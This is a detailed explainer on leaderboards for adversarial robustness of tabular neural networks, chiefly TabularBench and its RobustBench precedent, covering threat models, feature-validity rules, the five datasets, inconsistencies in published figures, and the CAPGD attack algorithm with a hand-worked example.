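# Leaderboards for the adversarial robustness of tabular deep learning: what they measure and how to compare their results

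## What a robustness leaderboard for tabular models fixes

In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a loan application, a network connection or a web address, and each column holds one feature. Tabular deep learning trains neural networks on such rows, usually to classify them. A robustness leaderboard publicly ranks these networks by how often they stay correct when someone deliberately alters the rows to fool them.

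A phishing link leads to a fraudulent site that imitates a real one, and a detector can try to catch it from the address and a few facts about the site. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy), the main public benchmark for the adversarial robustness of tabular deep learning, represents each address as a row of 63 features, including the URL's length, counts of substrings such as "www" and "&", whether a brand name appears in the domain or path, and the site's page rank. An attacker who controls the link can lengthen the path, drop an ampersand or move the brand name. The page is still fraudulent, but the row has changed, and a neural network may now label it legitimate. In *TabularBench*'s tests, one network, a TabTransformer, caught 93.6% of the phishing addresses before such an attack and 8.9% after it.

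This is an evasion attack: the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes the input at prediction time. A successful altered row is an adversarial example. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 53 attack papers, give the usual definition, which comes from work on images. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example $x^{\text{adv}}$ satisfies

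$$\|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x^{\text{adv}}) \neq y.$$

The first condition keeps the altered input within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and the second requires the model to make a wrong prediction on the altered input. Tables need a third condition, that the altered row could exist.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In phishing detection, for example, the attacker wants a malicious URL to pass as legitimate. The attacker may know everything about the detector, including its weights (a white-box attack), or may see only its outputs (a black-box attack). The attacker can rewrite much of the URL, but can't raise the site's page rank by doing so.

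The standard defence is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples made against the network directly into its training loop (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Trained this way, the same TabTransformer design caught 93.9% of phishing addresses before the attack and 56.7% after.

### What has to stay the same

Whether 56.7% is a good score depends on what other models score on the same test. Two tests are the same only if they use the same rows, allow the attacker the same changes, run the same attack with the same budget, and count results the same way.

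The attack causes the most trouble, because nobody measures robust accuracy directly. Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of examples that a model gets right under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the image-classification leaderboard on which TabularBench draws, that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks under the usual distance limits. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the examples that the model still gets right. The result is an upper bound, since the attack may have missed changes that would make the model fail. In the worst case they describe, a model by Xiao and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, but the leaderboard's standard attacks lowered it to 18.5%. Rerunning one of those attacks on the same model with 30 random restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%.

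The choice of test data also affects the score. A tutorial in the RobustBench software documentation, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, attacks one well-known model on 50 images. The model's robust accuracy is 58% under a simple gradient attack and 52% under two better ones. Its official figure is 59.53%, even though the official attack suite is stronger than anything in the tutorial. The small sample probably explains the gap, since each of the 50 images is worth two percentage points, while the official figure comes from the standard test set. A comparison of the tutorial's 52% with another model's leaderboard score would therefore mostly reflect noise.

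A larger $\epsilon$ gives the attacker more permitted changes to choose from, so it can lower true robust accuracy but never raise it. In late 2020, the RobustBench website even carried a note under entries that used a limit of 0.031 instead of the leaderboard's 8/255, which is about one per cent larger.

A leaderboard also has to fix the metric. Croce and colleagues repeat a criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for averaging over several attacks when it should have taken the worst case. Suppose a model with perfect clean accuracy is tested against five attacks, and each makes it misclassify a different tenth of the rows. Its average robust accuracy is 90%, but an attacker who can try all five attacks succeeds on half the rows, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%.

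### The precedent from images

RobustBench fixes these choices by keeping a separate ranking for each threat model, with one perturbation size per ranking. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range (the $\ell_\infty$ limit). CIFAR-10 also has a second ranking, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5 (the $\ell_2$ limit). For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the $\ell_\infty$ limit is 4/255. The attacker has full white-box knowledge of the model.

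The attack is AutoAttack, a sequence of four methods that needs no tuning by hand:

1. a version of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the model's error and pulls the image back inside the permitted distance, with automatic step sizes;
2. the same method with a different error function, based on the margin between the model's class scores;
3. a targeted form of the FAB attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
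4. Square Attack, a black-box method that works without gradients.

Each method runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The attacks rely mostly on gradients, so a defence can score well by disrupting the gradients without making the model harder to fool. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude models that have zero gradients, use randomness in their predictions, or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. They admit that this may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable results for fewer defences to inflated results for all of them. That seems the right choice for a ranking, since one inflated entry at the top misleads readers.

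The leaderboard also has safeguards in case AutoAttack overestimates a model's robustness. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient methods achieved, because an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients should not beat attacks that do. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard shows the lowest result in a separate column of "best known" robust accuracy. The corrections are sometimes tiny (66.58% became 66.56% for the leading entry of 2021), but they could be large for a model that had been adapted to AutoAttack.

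Research activity on RobustBench has slowed. As of August 2025, the last change to its code recorded by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, was on 31 March 2025. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 robust models across four rankings, with CIFAR-10 entries dating from 2018 to 2024. The best CIFAR-10 score under the 8/255 limit rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to 73.71%, which the package's own table lists for a model from 2024.

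Bunzel, however, ranks a different model first, MeanSparse, with 75.28%. The package table ranks MeanSparse second, with 73.10%. This is probably because Bunzel reports AutoAttack scores while the package lists the best known ones. The package does so for at least the leading entry of 2021, where it gives the corrected 66.56%. If so, first place on the most studied robustness leaderboard depends on which of the two attack columns one reads.

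Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robust models report clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) but rarely report what an ordinary model of the same design would reach, so readers can't see how much robustness lowered accuracy. He estimates that models on the CIFAR-10 ranking with the 8/255 limit lose an average of 7.59 percentage points compared with ordinary models of matched architecture, though he had to approximate the match for more than half of them.

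### Why the design does not carry over to tables

The columns of a table can differ in type and range, an attacker may not be allowed to change some of them, and a small change to one value can make the row invalid. In an image, all pixel values have the same type and range, and the attacker is allowed to change any of them, and a small change to one doesn't make the image invalid.

Columns have different types. A loan application might hold an income in euros, a whole number of open accounts and an employment status from a fixed list. A gradient step that moves the employment status 3% of the way towards "retired" doesn't produce a valid value. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the usual remedies, which are to clip, round or project the altered values back to valid ones.

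Other features are outside the attacker's control, such as date of birth, which doesn't change. Simonetto and colleagues add a less obvious example from credit scoring, where the lender often computes some features internally after the customer has filled in the form. An outsider doesn't see these features or set them directly.

The hardest problem is that features depend on one another. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. In the phishing data, the hostname can't be longer than the whole URL, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. An attack borrowed from images changes each number separately, so it constantly breaks such rules. A real system could detect the contradiction and quarantine the row before the classifier's answer took effect. If-then rules also have no useful gradient, so a method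 that only follows gradients may never find a valid row even where one exists.

TabularBench counts an invalid row as a failed attack. An attack that ignores the rules for valid rows can therefore fail often, and the model then looks robust because the attack was weak.

Distance is also a weaker guide for tabular data than for images. RobustBench takes its limits from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same, and a person can check this by looking at two photographs but not by looking at two table rows. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one feature but can turn a good loan into a bad one, in which case the model *should* change its answer. Simonetto and colleagues say they use the $\ell_2$ distance because nobody has tested the alternatives against human judgement or against each other.

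### TabularBench

*Tabular Bench* (2024) is by Thibault Simonetto and Maxime Cordy of the University of Luxembourg and Salah Ghamizi of the Luxembourg research institute LIST and RIKEN AIP in Japan. It appeared as a preprint in August 2024 and in the datasets and benchmarks track of the NeurIPS conference that year. Both versions report the same figures in their main table of clean and robust accuracy. The benchmark is also part of Simonetto's doctoral thesis. He applied his methods to a case from the bank BGL BNP Paribas, one of the project's funders.

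The leaderboard's design follows RobustBench closely, with additions for tabular data. Its dataset zoo has five prepared datasets (botnet traffic, consumer loans, malware, phishing URLs and survival in intensive care), each with a machine-readable list of rules that its rows must obey. Users can add rules in something close to ordinary notation, and a parser turns them into checks. The zoo also includes synthetic rows from several data generators for training, but every evaluation uses real rows.

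The model zoo holds networks of five architectures, each given ordinary or adversarial training, either on real data alone or with one of six ways of adding artificial rows. That makes 14 training methods and 70 models per dataset. Five datasets would give 350 models, but the paper's headline figure is "over 200". The experiments with artificial rows leave out the malware data, because the malware models already withstood the attack without them. Unlike RobustBench, the zoo includes, for nearly every adversarially trained network, one with the same architecture and ordinary training. Readers can therefore see how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, which Bunzel had to reconstruct for images.

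A third component runs the test. In RobustBench one line of code takes a model, a dataset and a threat model, and returns clean and robust accuracy. The TabularBench line looks much the same:

`benchmark(dataset='LCLD', model="TabTr_Cutmix", distance='L2', constraints=True)`

LCLD is the loan dataset, and the model is a TabTransformer trained with extra rows made by mixing pairs of real ones. The last argument, which the image version lacks, makes the software account for the feature rules.

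That line is based on a fixed attack suite, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which Simonetto and colleagues modelled on AutoAttack. It runs a fast gradient method first, then a slower genetic search on the rows where the first method failed. Both methods are designed to avoid breaking the rules during the search.

The leaderboards report up to eight numbers for each model. Several refer to the critical class, which is the class whose rows the benchmark attacks, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic.

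| Column | What it reports |
|---|---|
| ID | correct answers on unaltered ("in-distribution") rows, apparently for the critical class only |
| ADV+CTR | correct answers after an attack that respects the feature rules |
| ADV | correct answers after an attack that ignores them |
| AUC | how well the model's scores separate the two classes, across all thresholds |
| Accuracy | correct answers on unaltered rows of both classes |
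| Precision | share of the model's positive calls that are right |
| Recall | share of true positives that the model finds |
| MCC | Matthews correlation coefficient, the overall agreement between predictions and labels; 0 means no better than chance |

The leaderboard ranks models' robustness by ADV+CTR. The last five columns report ordinary performance, because a network that labels every address as phishing would withstand any attack on phishing addresses but be useless.

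TabularBench is less protected than the benchmark it is modelled on if its attack suite proves too weak. Simonetto and colleagues tested with only one suite, CAA. They list the lack of adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, as a limitation, and promise to add better attacks as they appear. Until then, every robust accuracy in the ranking is an upper bound set by CAA alone.

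The ranking is also limited to neural networks, which are only one kind of tabular model. XGBoost, a decision-tree method and a common first choice for tabular data, appears in the paper only as a baseline for clean performance. It has the highest AUC on four of the five datasets, but the margins are small, and Simonetto and colleagues call the networks on par with it. A bank or hospital that runs XGBoost can't learn from these rankings how its model would perform under attack.

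TabularBench appears to be the only public leaderboard that ranks defended tabular networks by their accuracy under attack, though a small or recent rival may exist. In the TabularBench paper, Simonetto and colleagues list related benchmarks, including TabSurvey, which measures ordinary accuracy on tables, and TableShift, which measures accuracy when the data drift away from the training set. The adversarial benchmarks on their list cover images or language models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer benchmark as the first for tabular models to be continuously maintained. It has a public leaderboard and a standing team of maintainers, but it compares models on ordinary prediction.

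## Datasets and the rules a changed row must obey

TabularBench attaches a list of rules to each dataset, and an altered row counts against a model only if it obeys all of them. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, write $\Omega$ for the list and $x \models \Omega$ for a row that satisfies it. The attacker may add to a row $x$ any change $\delta$ in the set

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \models \Omega\}.$$

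Because of the second condition, a robustness score also depends on how well the rules are written. The Luxembourg team behind the benchmark worked out most of them itself from the feature definitions.

### Three kinds of rule

Some rules concern mutability, or which features the attacker can change. In the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues treat the 19 features under the lender's control as fixed. In the botnet data, 324 of the 756 features are fixed. An attack only has to leave the fixed features unchanged to obey these rules.

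Type and range rules apply to one feature at a time. According to TabularBench's online documentation, *Datasets*, each dataset comes with a small file that gives every column's type (integer, real number, category or date), its lowest and highest accepted values, and whether the attacker may change it. A count of ampersands, for example, has to be a whole number. For the loan data, the limits are the lowest and highest values in the training rows, so a row describing a real applicant who earns more than anyone in those rows would be invalid.

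Relation rules tie features to one another. The phishing data contain a simple linear one:

$$\text{hostname length} \le \text{URL length}.$$

The loan data contain a non-linear one, the standard formula for a monthly instalment $I$ on a loan of amount $L$ at monthly interest rate $R$ over $T$ months:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

And half of the phishing rules have the form "if $a$ is positive, then $b$ is positive". With $a$ as the number of times "http" occurs in the address and $b$ as the number of slashes:

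$$a > 0 \ \Rightarrow\ b > 0.$$

The benchmark states these relations in a language from *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021). The language has comparisons, the four basic arithmetic operations, "and", "or", and membership of a fixed list. It has no powers, so the instalment formula needs either an extension or a long series of multiplications. A rule can also refer to a feature's value in the original row, so it can forbid a decrease. The botnet data require this because the attacker can't reduce the number of connections.

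In the software, a user writes a relation as a line of Python such as `Feature(1) <= Feature(0)`.

### How a broken rule becomes a number

In the 2021 tests, a standard gradient attack fooled a botnet detector on every row, but none of the changed rows satisfied the rules. A yes-or-no check shows that a row is invalid, but not how far it is from a valid one. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each rule into a penalty, which is zero when the row obeys the rule and positive when it doesn't. An attack can try to reduce the total penalty while it looks for a row that the model misclassifies.

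| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b+\tau)$, with $\tau$ a tiny positive number |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
| $a$ is on a fixed list | distance from $a$ to the nearest value on the list |
| rule A and rule B | penalty of A plus penalty of B |
| rule A or rule B | the smaller of the two penalties |

Suppose an attack produces a row with a hostname of 30 characters and a URL of 25. The penalty is 5. For the instalment rule, take a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, which has an instalment of $332.14. If the attack lowers the amount to $9,000 and leaves the instalment alone, the formula gives $298.93, and the penalty is the difference, 33.21. (Both examples use ordinary units. The 2021 paper assumes features scaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes the numbers smaller.)

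The language has no "if", but "if $a>0$ then $b>0$" means the same as "$a \le 0$ or $b > 0$". By the table, its penalty is

$$\min\big(\max(0,\,a),\ \max(0,\,\tau - b)\big).$$

An address with two occurrences of "http" and no slash gets $\min(2, \tau) = \tau$. This contradiction therefore adds almost nothing to the total, while an instalment that is one dollar off adds 1. The total reliably indicates whether a row is valid, but not how badly it breaks the rules.

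Requiring a penalty of exactly zero is impractical with real data. The formula gives 332.1431 for the loan above, but a lender rounds to whole cents, so even the genuine row has a penalty of about 0.003. The benchmark's checker therefore lets the user set a tolerance. Simonetto and colleagues state that all the supplied data satisfy their rules.

The tolerance matters for comparisons because two people who set it differently may count different rows as valid. If the software follows the published table, the tolerance also has to be below $\tau$, or the address with "http" and no slash would pass.

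### The five datasets

Simonetto and colleagues set four criteria for a dataset:

1. it is public, with clear definitions of its features and preprocessing;
2. it comes from a real application and contains no simulated data;
3. it poses a meaningful problem with two classes;
4. its features obey relations, which either come with the data or follow from the feature definitions.

Only five datasets met the criteria after what the paper describes as an extensive review. None of the criteria requires a plausible attacker, or dates that would allow a test on later data.

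| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Relation rules | Class balance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| LCLD | predict loan default | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 80 / 20 |
| Malware | detect malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 45.5 / 54.5 |
| URL | detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50 / 50 |
| WiDS | predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 91.4 / 8.6 |

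These figures are from the paper's main table. The balance column gives the critical class second, though the order for Malware is inferred from the other rows.

The attacker is easiest to imagine for the URL dataset, because whoever runs a phishing site also chooses its address. Rewording the address doesn't affect features that come from outside services, such as the page rank or whether the domain has a DNS record.

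In CTU, the attacker runs infected machines on a university network. The features are total packets, bytes and durations for each port on a list of common ports. The attacker can send extra traffic to make the botnet look more ordinary, but can't make fewer connections, presumably because the botnet needs them to function. No packet may exceed 1,500 bytes.

In the Malware dataset, the attacker has written a malicious Windows program and wants a scanner to pass it as harmless. The features record which libraries and system functions the program imports, how it is divided into sections, and how often each byte value occurs. Only 88 of the 24,222 features are fixed. One of the seven rules is that the number of individual imports marked as present cannot exceed the total number of imports in the file. The attacker should be able to add an unused import easily, but removing one that the program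 needs would break it.

Every row in LCLD describes a loan that the company Lending Club approved, and the label records whether the borrower repaid it or the lender wrote it off. The attack therefore starts from a borrower who defaulted and tries to make the model predict repayment. Simonetto and colleagues instead describe the dataset as accepted and rejected credit requests, and the attacker as someone who wants a rejection overturned. The applicant can change the features that the lender doesn't control, which would naturally include the amount requested.

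The WiDS data come from a 2020 contest run by the organisation Women in Data Science. Their restricted health-data licence fits poorly with the criterion of public availability. WiDS also offers the weakest motive for an attack. The attacker in the benchmark alters the records of patients who died to try to make the model predict survival. Simonetto and colleagues mention triage as a possible use, but triage gives nobody an obvious reason for this attack. A relative or doctor who wanted a scarce bed for a patient would more likely try to make the patient look sicker.

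The WiDS score makes more sense as a worst-case test of faulty measurements and typing errors than of deliberate tampering, though somebody could falsify a record to hide a patient's decline. The test is still harsher than reality, since real errors aren't chosen to fool the model.

### Which datasets separate models

A dataset helps rank models only if they score differently on it. The table below gives the lowest and highest robust accuracy among the benchmark's five network designs when trained without artificial rows. It leaves out two adversarially trained TabNets, one on CTU and one on LCLD, that had collapsed to predicting the same class for nearly every row.

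| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 93.0 to 97.0 | 92.0 to 99.0 |
| CTU | 0.0 to 95.3 | 94.0 to 97.1 |
| URL | 8.9 to 58.0 | 56.2 to 91.8 |
| LCLD | 0.0 to 53.6 | 10.4 to 70.3 |
| WiDS | 5.3 to 60.9 | 45.2 to 66.6 |

The malware dataset doesn't distinguish models by robustness, because no network loses more than two percentage points under attack, even without a defence. Simonetto and colleagues call the malware models completely robust and therefore left them out of the experiments with artificial rows.

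"Completely robust" is probably too strong, because a weak attack would produce the same numbers. The attack is much slower on this dataset than on URL, taking 936 to 4,008 seconds per 1,000 rows, depending on the network, compared with 17 to 73 seconds. In the 2021 tests, the genetic search that TabularBench also uses succeeded on 39.3% of malware rows against a random forest (a set of decision trees). That was a different kind of model, and the attack budget may have differed, but the result suggests that successful attacks are possible on this data.

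The distance limit may be part of the explanation. Many of the malware features are yes-or-no flags, and on a scale from 0 to 1, flipping a single flag moves the row by a distance of 1. Under the benchmark's usual limit of 0.5, the attacker couldn't add even one import. The limit for Malware may be larger, though, since the paper's budget plots go up to 50 for this dataset and only up to 5 for the others. Simonetto and colleagues suggest using Malware to test future attacks, which seems a better use than ranking defences.

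CTU separates models only slightly better. The paper's detailed results list 60 CTU models, including those trained with artificial rows. By this reference's count, 15 of them have collapsed, going by their clean scores of 0 to 1.5% or exactly 100% on botnet rows, and 32 of the other 45 lose less than one percentage point under attack. Most of the separation comes from a few large failures. An ordinary TabNet drops from 96.1% to zero, and four ordinary VIME networks end up between 22.9% and 67.0%.

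The test set also has very few botnet rows to attack, roughly 407 (0.74% of about 55,000). Each row therefore accounts for about a quarter of a percentage point, and models at 95.1% and 95.3% differ by a single row. Seventeen of the 60 models have a clean score of exactly 95.3%, so they probably all detect the same 388 rows and miss the same 19. The dataset is named `ctu_13_neris` in the software, which suggests that the traffic comes from a single botnet, Neris. That would help explain why so many different models have the same score.

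Scores under attack vary more between models on the other three datasets, URL, LCLD and WiDS. On URL, ordinary networks with almost identical clean scores (92.5% to 94.4%) score between 8.9% and 58.0% under attack, and adversarial training raises every design's score. The spread is just as wide on LCLD, but clean performance there is mediocre. Every ordinary network recognises less than 70% of the defaulted loans, so an attack has fewer correct answers to overturn. On WiDS, one ordinary network, TabNet, scores very low, while the other four are within about 15 points of one another. An average over all five datasets would mix these differences with two sets of nearly constant scores, so it is better to read the datasets separately.

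### Figures that disagree

Anyone who tries to reproduce the benchmark will find several dataset descriptions that don't match. They appear in both the August 2024 preprint and the conference version.

| Item | One version | Another version | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD features | 28 | 47 | counts before and after encoding |
| LCLD relation rules | 9, all non-linear | 10 (3 linear, 7 non-linear) | unclear |
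| LCLD name in code | `lcld_v2_iid` | `lcld_time` | possibly two ways of splitting the rows |
| URL relation rules | 14 linear | 7 linear, 7 if-then | 7 and 7 |
| CTU relation rules | 360 linear | 326 linear, 34 non-linear | 326 and 34 |
| WiDS relation rules | 31 | 30 | unclear |
| WiDS output to flip | predicted survival | predicted death | predicted death |
| Malware class balance | 45.5 / 54.5 | 50 / 50 | 45.5 / 54.5, with the other rounded |
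| WiDS, ordinary STG, robust accuracy | 50.3% | 63.8% | 63.8% |

The two feature counts for LCLD probably describe the same data. One-hot encoding replaces a category column with a yes-or-no column for each category, and the figure of 47 comes from a passage that counts the columns after this step. The 2021 paper also lists 94 range conditions for the loan data, which is two for each of 47 features. But encoding doesn't obviously explain the missing tenth rule. The online documentation gives both feature counts without explaining the difference.

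The two code names could matter more, because "iid" usually refers to a random split between training and test rows, while "time" suggests a split by date. The paper describes a random split of LCLD, with about 915,000 training rows and 305,000 test rows, yet the code example in its appendix loads `lcld_time`. On the software's download page, Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that names in the code differ from the paper "for technical reasons" and refer users to a separate file that maps one to the other, but mapping the names doesn't settle the counts. The safest course is to load the dataset and report its number of columns, number of rules and split alongside any score.

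The discrepancy for WiDS affects a ranking. The main results give 50.3% for STG, one of the five network designs, while the detailed results give 63.8%. The lower figure looks like a copying slip, because it is identical to the entry for VIME in the next column. The higher figure would make STG the most robust of the ordinarily trained networks on WiDS, ahead of RLN at 60.9%.

The appendix also seems to head the phishing data with the name of a different collection, "ISCX-URL2016". The text below that heading cites Hannousse and Yahiouche (2021), whose 5,715 legitimate and 5,715 phishing addresses add up to the benchmark's 11,430 rows.

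### What the rules miss

Dyrmishi and colleagues call an altered row feasible if it obeys the kinds of rule described above, and plausible if it also looks realistic and coherent to someone who knows the field. Semantic preservation further requires that the change leave the row's real-world meaning, and therefore its correct label, intact. TabularBench checks feasibility directly. For plausibility and semantic preservation, it relies on the distance limit, which Dyrmishi and colleagues consider a weak guide for tables.

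A row can easily be feasible and still look wrong. One example is a credit applicant whose reported income has risen slightly and no longer fits their employment status or declared expenses. LCLD allows similar cases. A row that combines the lowest income in the training data with the largest loan stays within both ranges and is valid unless one of the nine or ten relations links the two, though a loan officer might reject it at a glance. Simonetto and colleagues cite work with a major bank which found that small, inconspicuous changes still matter where staff can check cases by hand.

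Every row that describes a real object satisfies the rules, since a rule that real rows broke would be a mistake, but a row can satisfy them all without describing anything real. In Malware, an attack may produce a combination of imports and byte frequencies that no working program has, and seven relations over 24,222 features are unlikely to rule out every such combination.

An attack could avoid this by editing the program itself and recomputing the features, which guarantees that a real program has those features. Simonetto and colleagues point out that such attacks need transformations designed for each field and take more computation. Written rules are a reasonable compromise for a benchmark that covers finance, medicine and security with a single attack suite.

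Errors in the rules affect how to read the scores. A missing rule lets the attack succeed with rows that couldn't occur, which makes a model look weaker than it is. A range that is too narrow, such as one taken from the training data, forbids changes that a real attacker could make, which makes the model look stronger. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound only for the rows that the rules allow, and the published figure could be too high or too low for real attackers.

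Whether a changed row keeps its label depends on the dataset. A phishing address is still a phishing address after the attacker rewords it. Botnet traffic and malware also keep their labels if the altered version still works. In WiDS, editing a patient's record does not change whether the patient died.

LCLD is the exception, because its label is an outcome that came after the application. Someone who asks for $6,000 instead of $10,000 over the same term has a lower instalment and may well repay. A model that switches its prediction to "repaid" could then be right, but the benchmark would still count a successful attack. Nobody can check whether the prediction is right, because the smaller loan was never made. Some of the successful attacks on LCLD models may therefore be correct predictions.

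### How far the datasets resemble deployed systems

Deployed models work on data that arrive after training, often with many more features than researchers have. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) examined 100 datasets from academic benchmarks for tabular models with these two differences in mind. They found 53 that probably change over time, but only 15 with the timestamps needed to train on earlier rows and test on later ones. Eleven datasets leaked information about the answers, for example through near-duplicate rows or bad splits.

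They then assembled eight industrial datasets with time-based splits. Four come from Kaggle contests and four from production systems at a large technology company. The median number of features is 261, compared with 10 to 23 in the earlier benchmarks.

Both changes altered the ranking of models on ordinary prediction. Gradient-boosted decision trees (the family that includes XGBoost) and simple neural networks with a special encoding of numerical features did best, while most of the newer, more complex models lost the advantage they had shown on academic data. Splitting by time also narrowed XGBoost's lead. The split alone can change which model comes first, so the uncertainty over `lcld_v2_iid` and `lcld_time` could affect the rankings.

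TabularBench does fairly well on the number of features, with a median of 186 over its five datasets. Simonetto and colleagues noticed that many public versions of LCLD made the prediction trivial, so they prevented leakage by removing every feature that wouldn't be available when the customer applies. But LCLD still has few features by industrial standards, with 28 or 47 compared to 696 in TabReD's loan-default dataset.

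The larger gap is in testing for change over time. The paper describes a random split for LCLD, which mixes earlier and later loans in both training and testing, so the results don't measure how a model performs after the economy changes. This matters more for security data, because phishers and botnet operators change their methods when detectors improve. A model that withstands small changes to phishing addresses collected by 2021 may still fail on an unaltered address from a later campaign.

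Rubachev and colleagues didn't attack any of their models, so TabReD doesn't show that TabularBench's robustness rankings would change under a time-based split. They acknowledge that their benchmark has no medical data, and none of its eight tasks concerns security, so loan default is the only task it shares with TabularBench.

TabularBench also could not adopt the TabReD datasets as they are. Five of the eight are regression tasks, such as predicting a house price or a delivery time, and the other three are binary classification tasks. Rubachev and colleagues also list the lack of precise feature information as a limitation, and without it nobody can work out which relations a valid row has to satisfy.

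## How the attack suite searches for errors

Once the rules are written, a model's score depends on how well the attack searches for rows that obey them and still fool the model. TabularBench's attack suite, CAA, combines CAPGD, which follows the network's gradients, with MOEVA, the genetic search. An earlier version, described in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), also included an older gradient attack, CPGD. The 2024 version leaves CPGD out because CAPGD fooled the models on every row where CPGD did.

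### CAPGD

The gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the network's error grows as that feature changes. An attack on images simply follows it. CAPGD, as Simonetto and colleagues define it, follows the gradient of a modified loss:

$$\mathcal{L}'(x) = l(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is large when the network $h$ gives the true label $y$ a low score. The second is the total penalty for broken rules. An attack that raises $\mathcal{L}'$ therefore searches for rows that the network misclassifies and that break few rules. The formula does not weight the two terms, so a large increase in the loss can outweigh the penalty for a broken rule.

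The attack runs twice on each row, once from the original values and once from a random point within the permitted distance $\epsilon$. After a plain first step, each iteration $k$ computes

$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} \nabla \mathcal{L}'(x^{(k)})\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = R_\Omega\Big(P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)\Big).$$

In words:

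1. Move the row along the gradient by a step of size $\eta$. If it is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, project it back to the nearest point within that distance ($P_S$).
2. Add momentum. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the row makes three quarters of the new move plus a quarter of its previous move, which smooths out sudden changes of direction. Project again.
3. Repair the equations that the move has broken ($R_\Omega$).
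4. Keep the new row if its $\mathcal{L}'$ is the highest so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.

(Anyone who implements this from the June 2024 preprint should know that its momentum formula has a misprint, $x^{(k+1)}$ for $x^{(k-1)}$ in the last bracket. The conference version corrects it.)

The repair works only on rules of the form "this feature equals that expression", such as the formula for a loan instalment. It replaces the feature's value with the value of the expression. It also respects ranges, types and fixed features, but only the penalty addresses inequalities and if-then rules. Repair can push a row beyond $\epsilon$ again. The next iteration brings it back within $\epsilon$, but nothing does so after the last iteration, so some repaired rows may fail the final distance check.

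The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, which is 1 under the paper's limit of 0.5. At a checkpoint the attack halves it if either of two things is true:

- the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint;
- the attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

(The paper's sentence about the first condition has it backwards, but the inequality below it is right.)

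The checkpoints fall at fractions $p_j$ of the run, with $p_0 = 0$, $p_1 = 0.22$ and

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06).$$

This gives 0, 0.22, 0.41, 0.57, 0.70, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99. Multiplying these by the 10 iterations and rounding up puts the checkpoints at 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. In the published pseudocode the loop ends at iteration 9, where halving comes too late to affect any step. So the attack can halve its step at most five times, after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which would leave the step at 1/32 of its initial size. Checkpoints are at most three iterations apart, and two rises out of three fall short of the three-quarters threshold, so a single step that fails to raise the loss triggers a halving.

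The pseudocode returns the row with the highest $\mathcal{L}'$, whether or not that row is valid, so the attack can discard a valid adversarial example it has already found. For example, a row with a classification loss of 3 and a penalty of 0.1 would replace a valid row with a loss of 2, and the attack would then count as a failure.

### A step by hand

Suppose a lender's model uses three features, all on the same scale: mortgage debt $m$, card debt $c$ and total debt $t$. The only rule is $t = m + c$. The model predicts default when $2m + 2c + t$ is above 1.5. An applicant who will default wants to understate the debts. The applicant's row is (0.4, 0.3, 0.7), which scores 2.1.

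Based on the gradient, the attack lowers the three features in the ratio 2:2:1. A step of length 0.3 subtracts 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Row | $m$ | $c$ | $t$ | Score | Distance | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 | yes |
| After the gradient step | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.30 | no |
| After repair | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.49 | yes |

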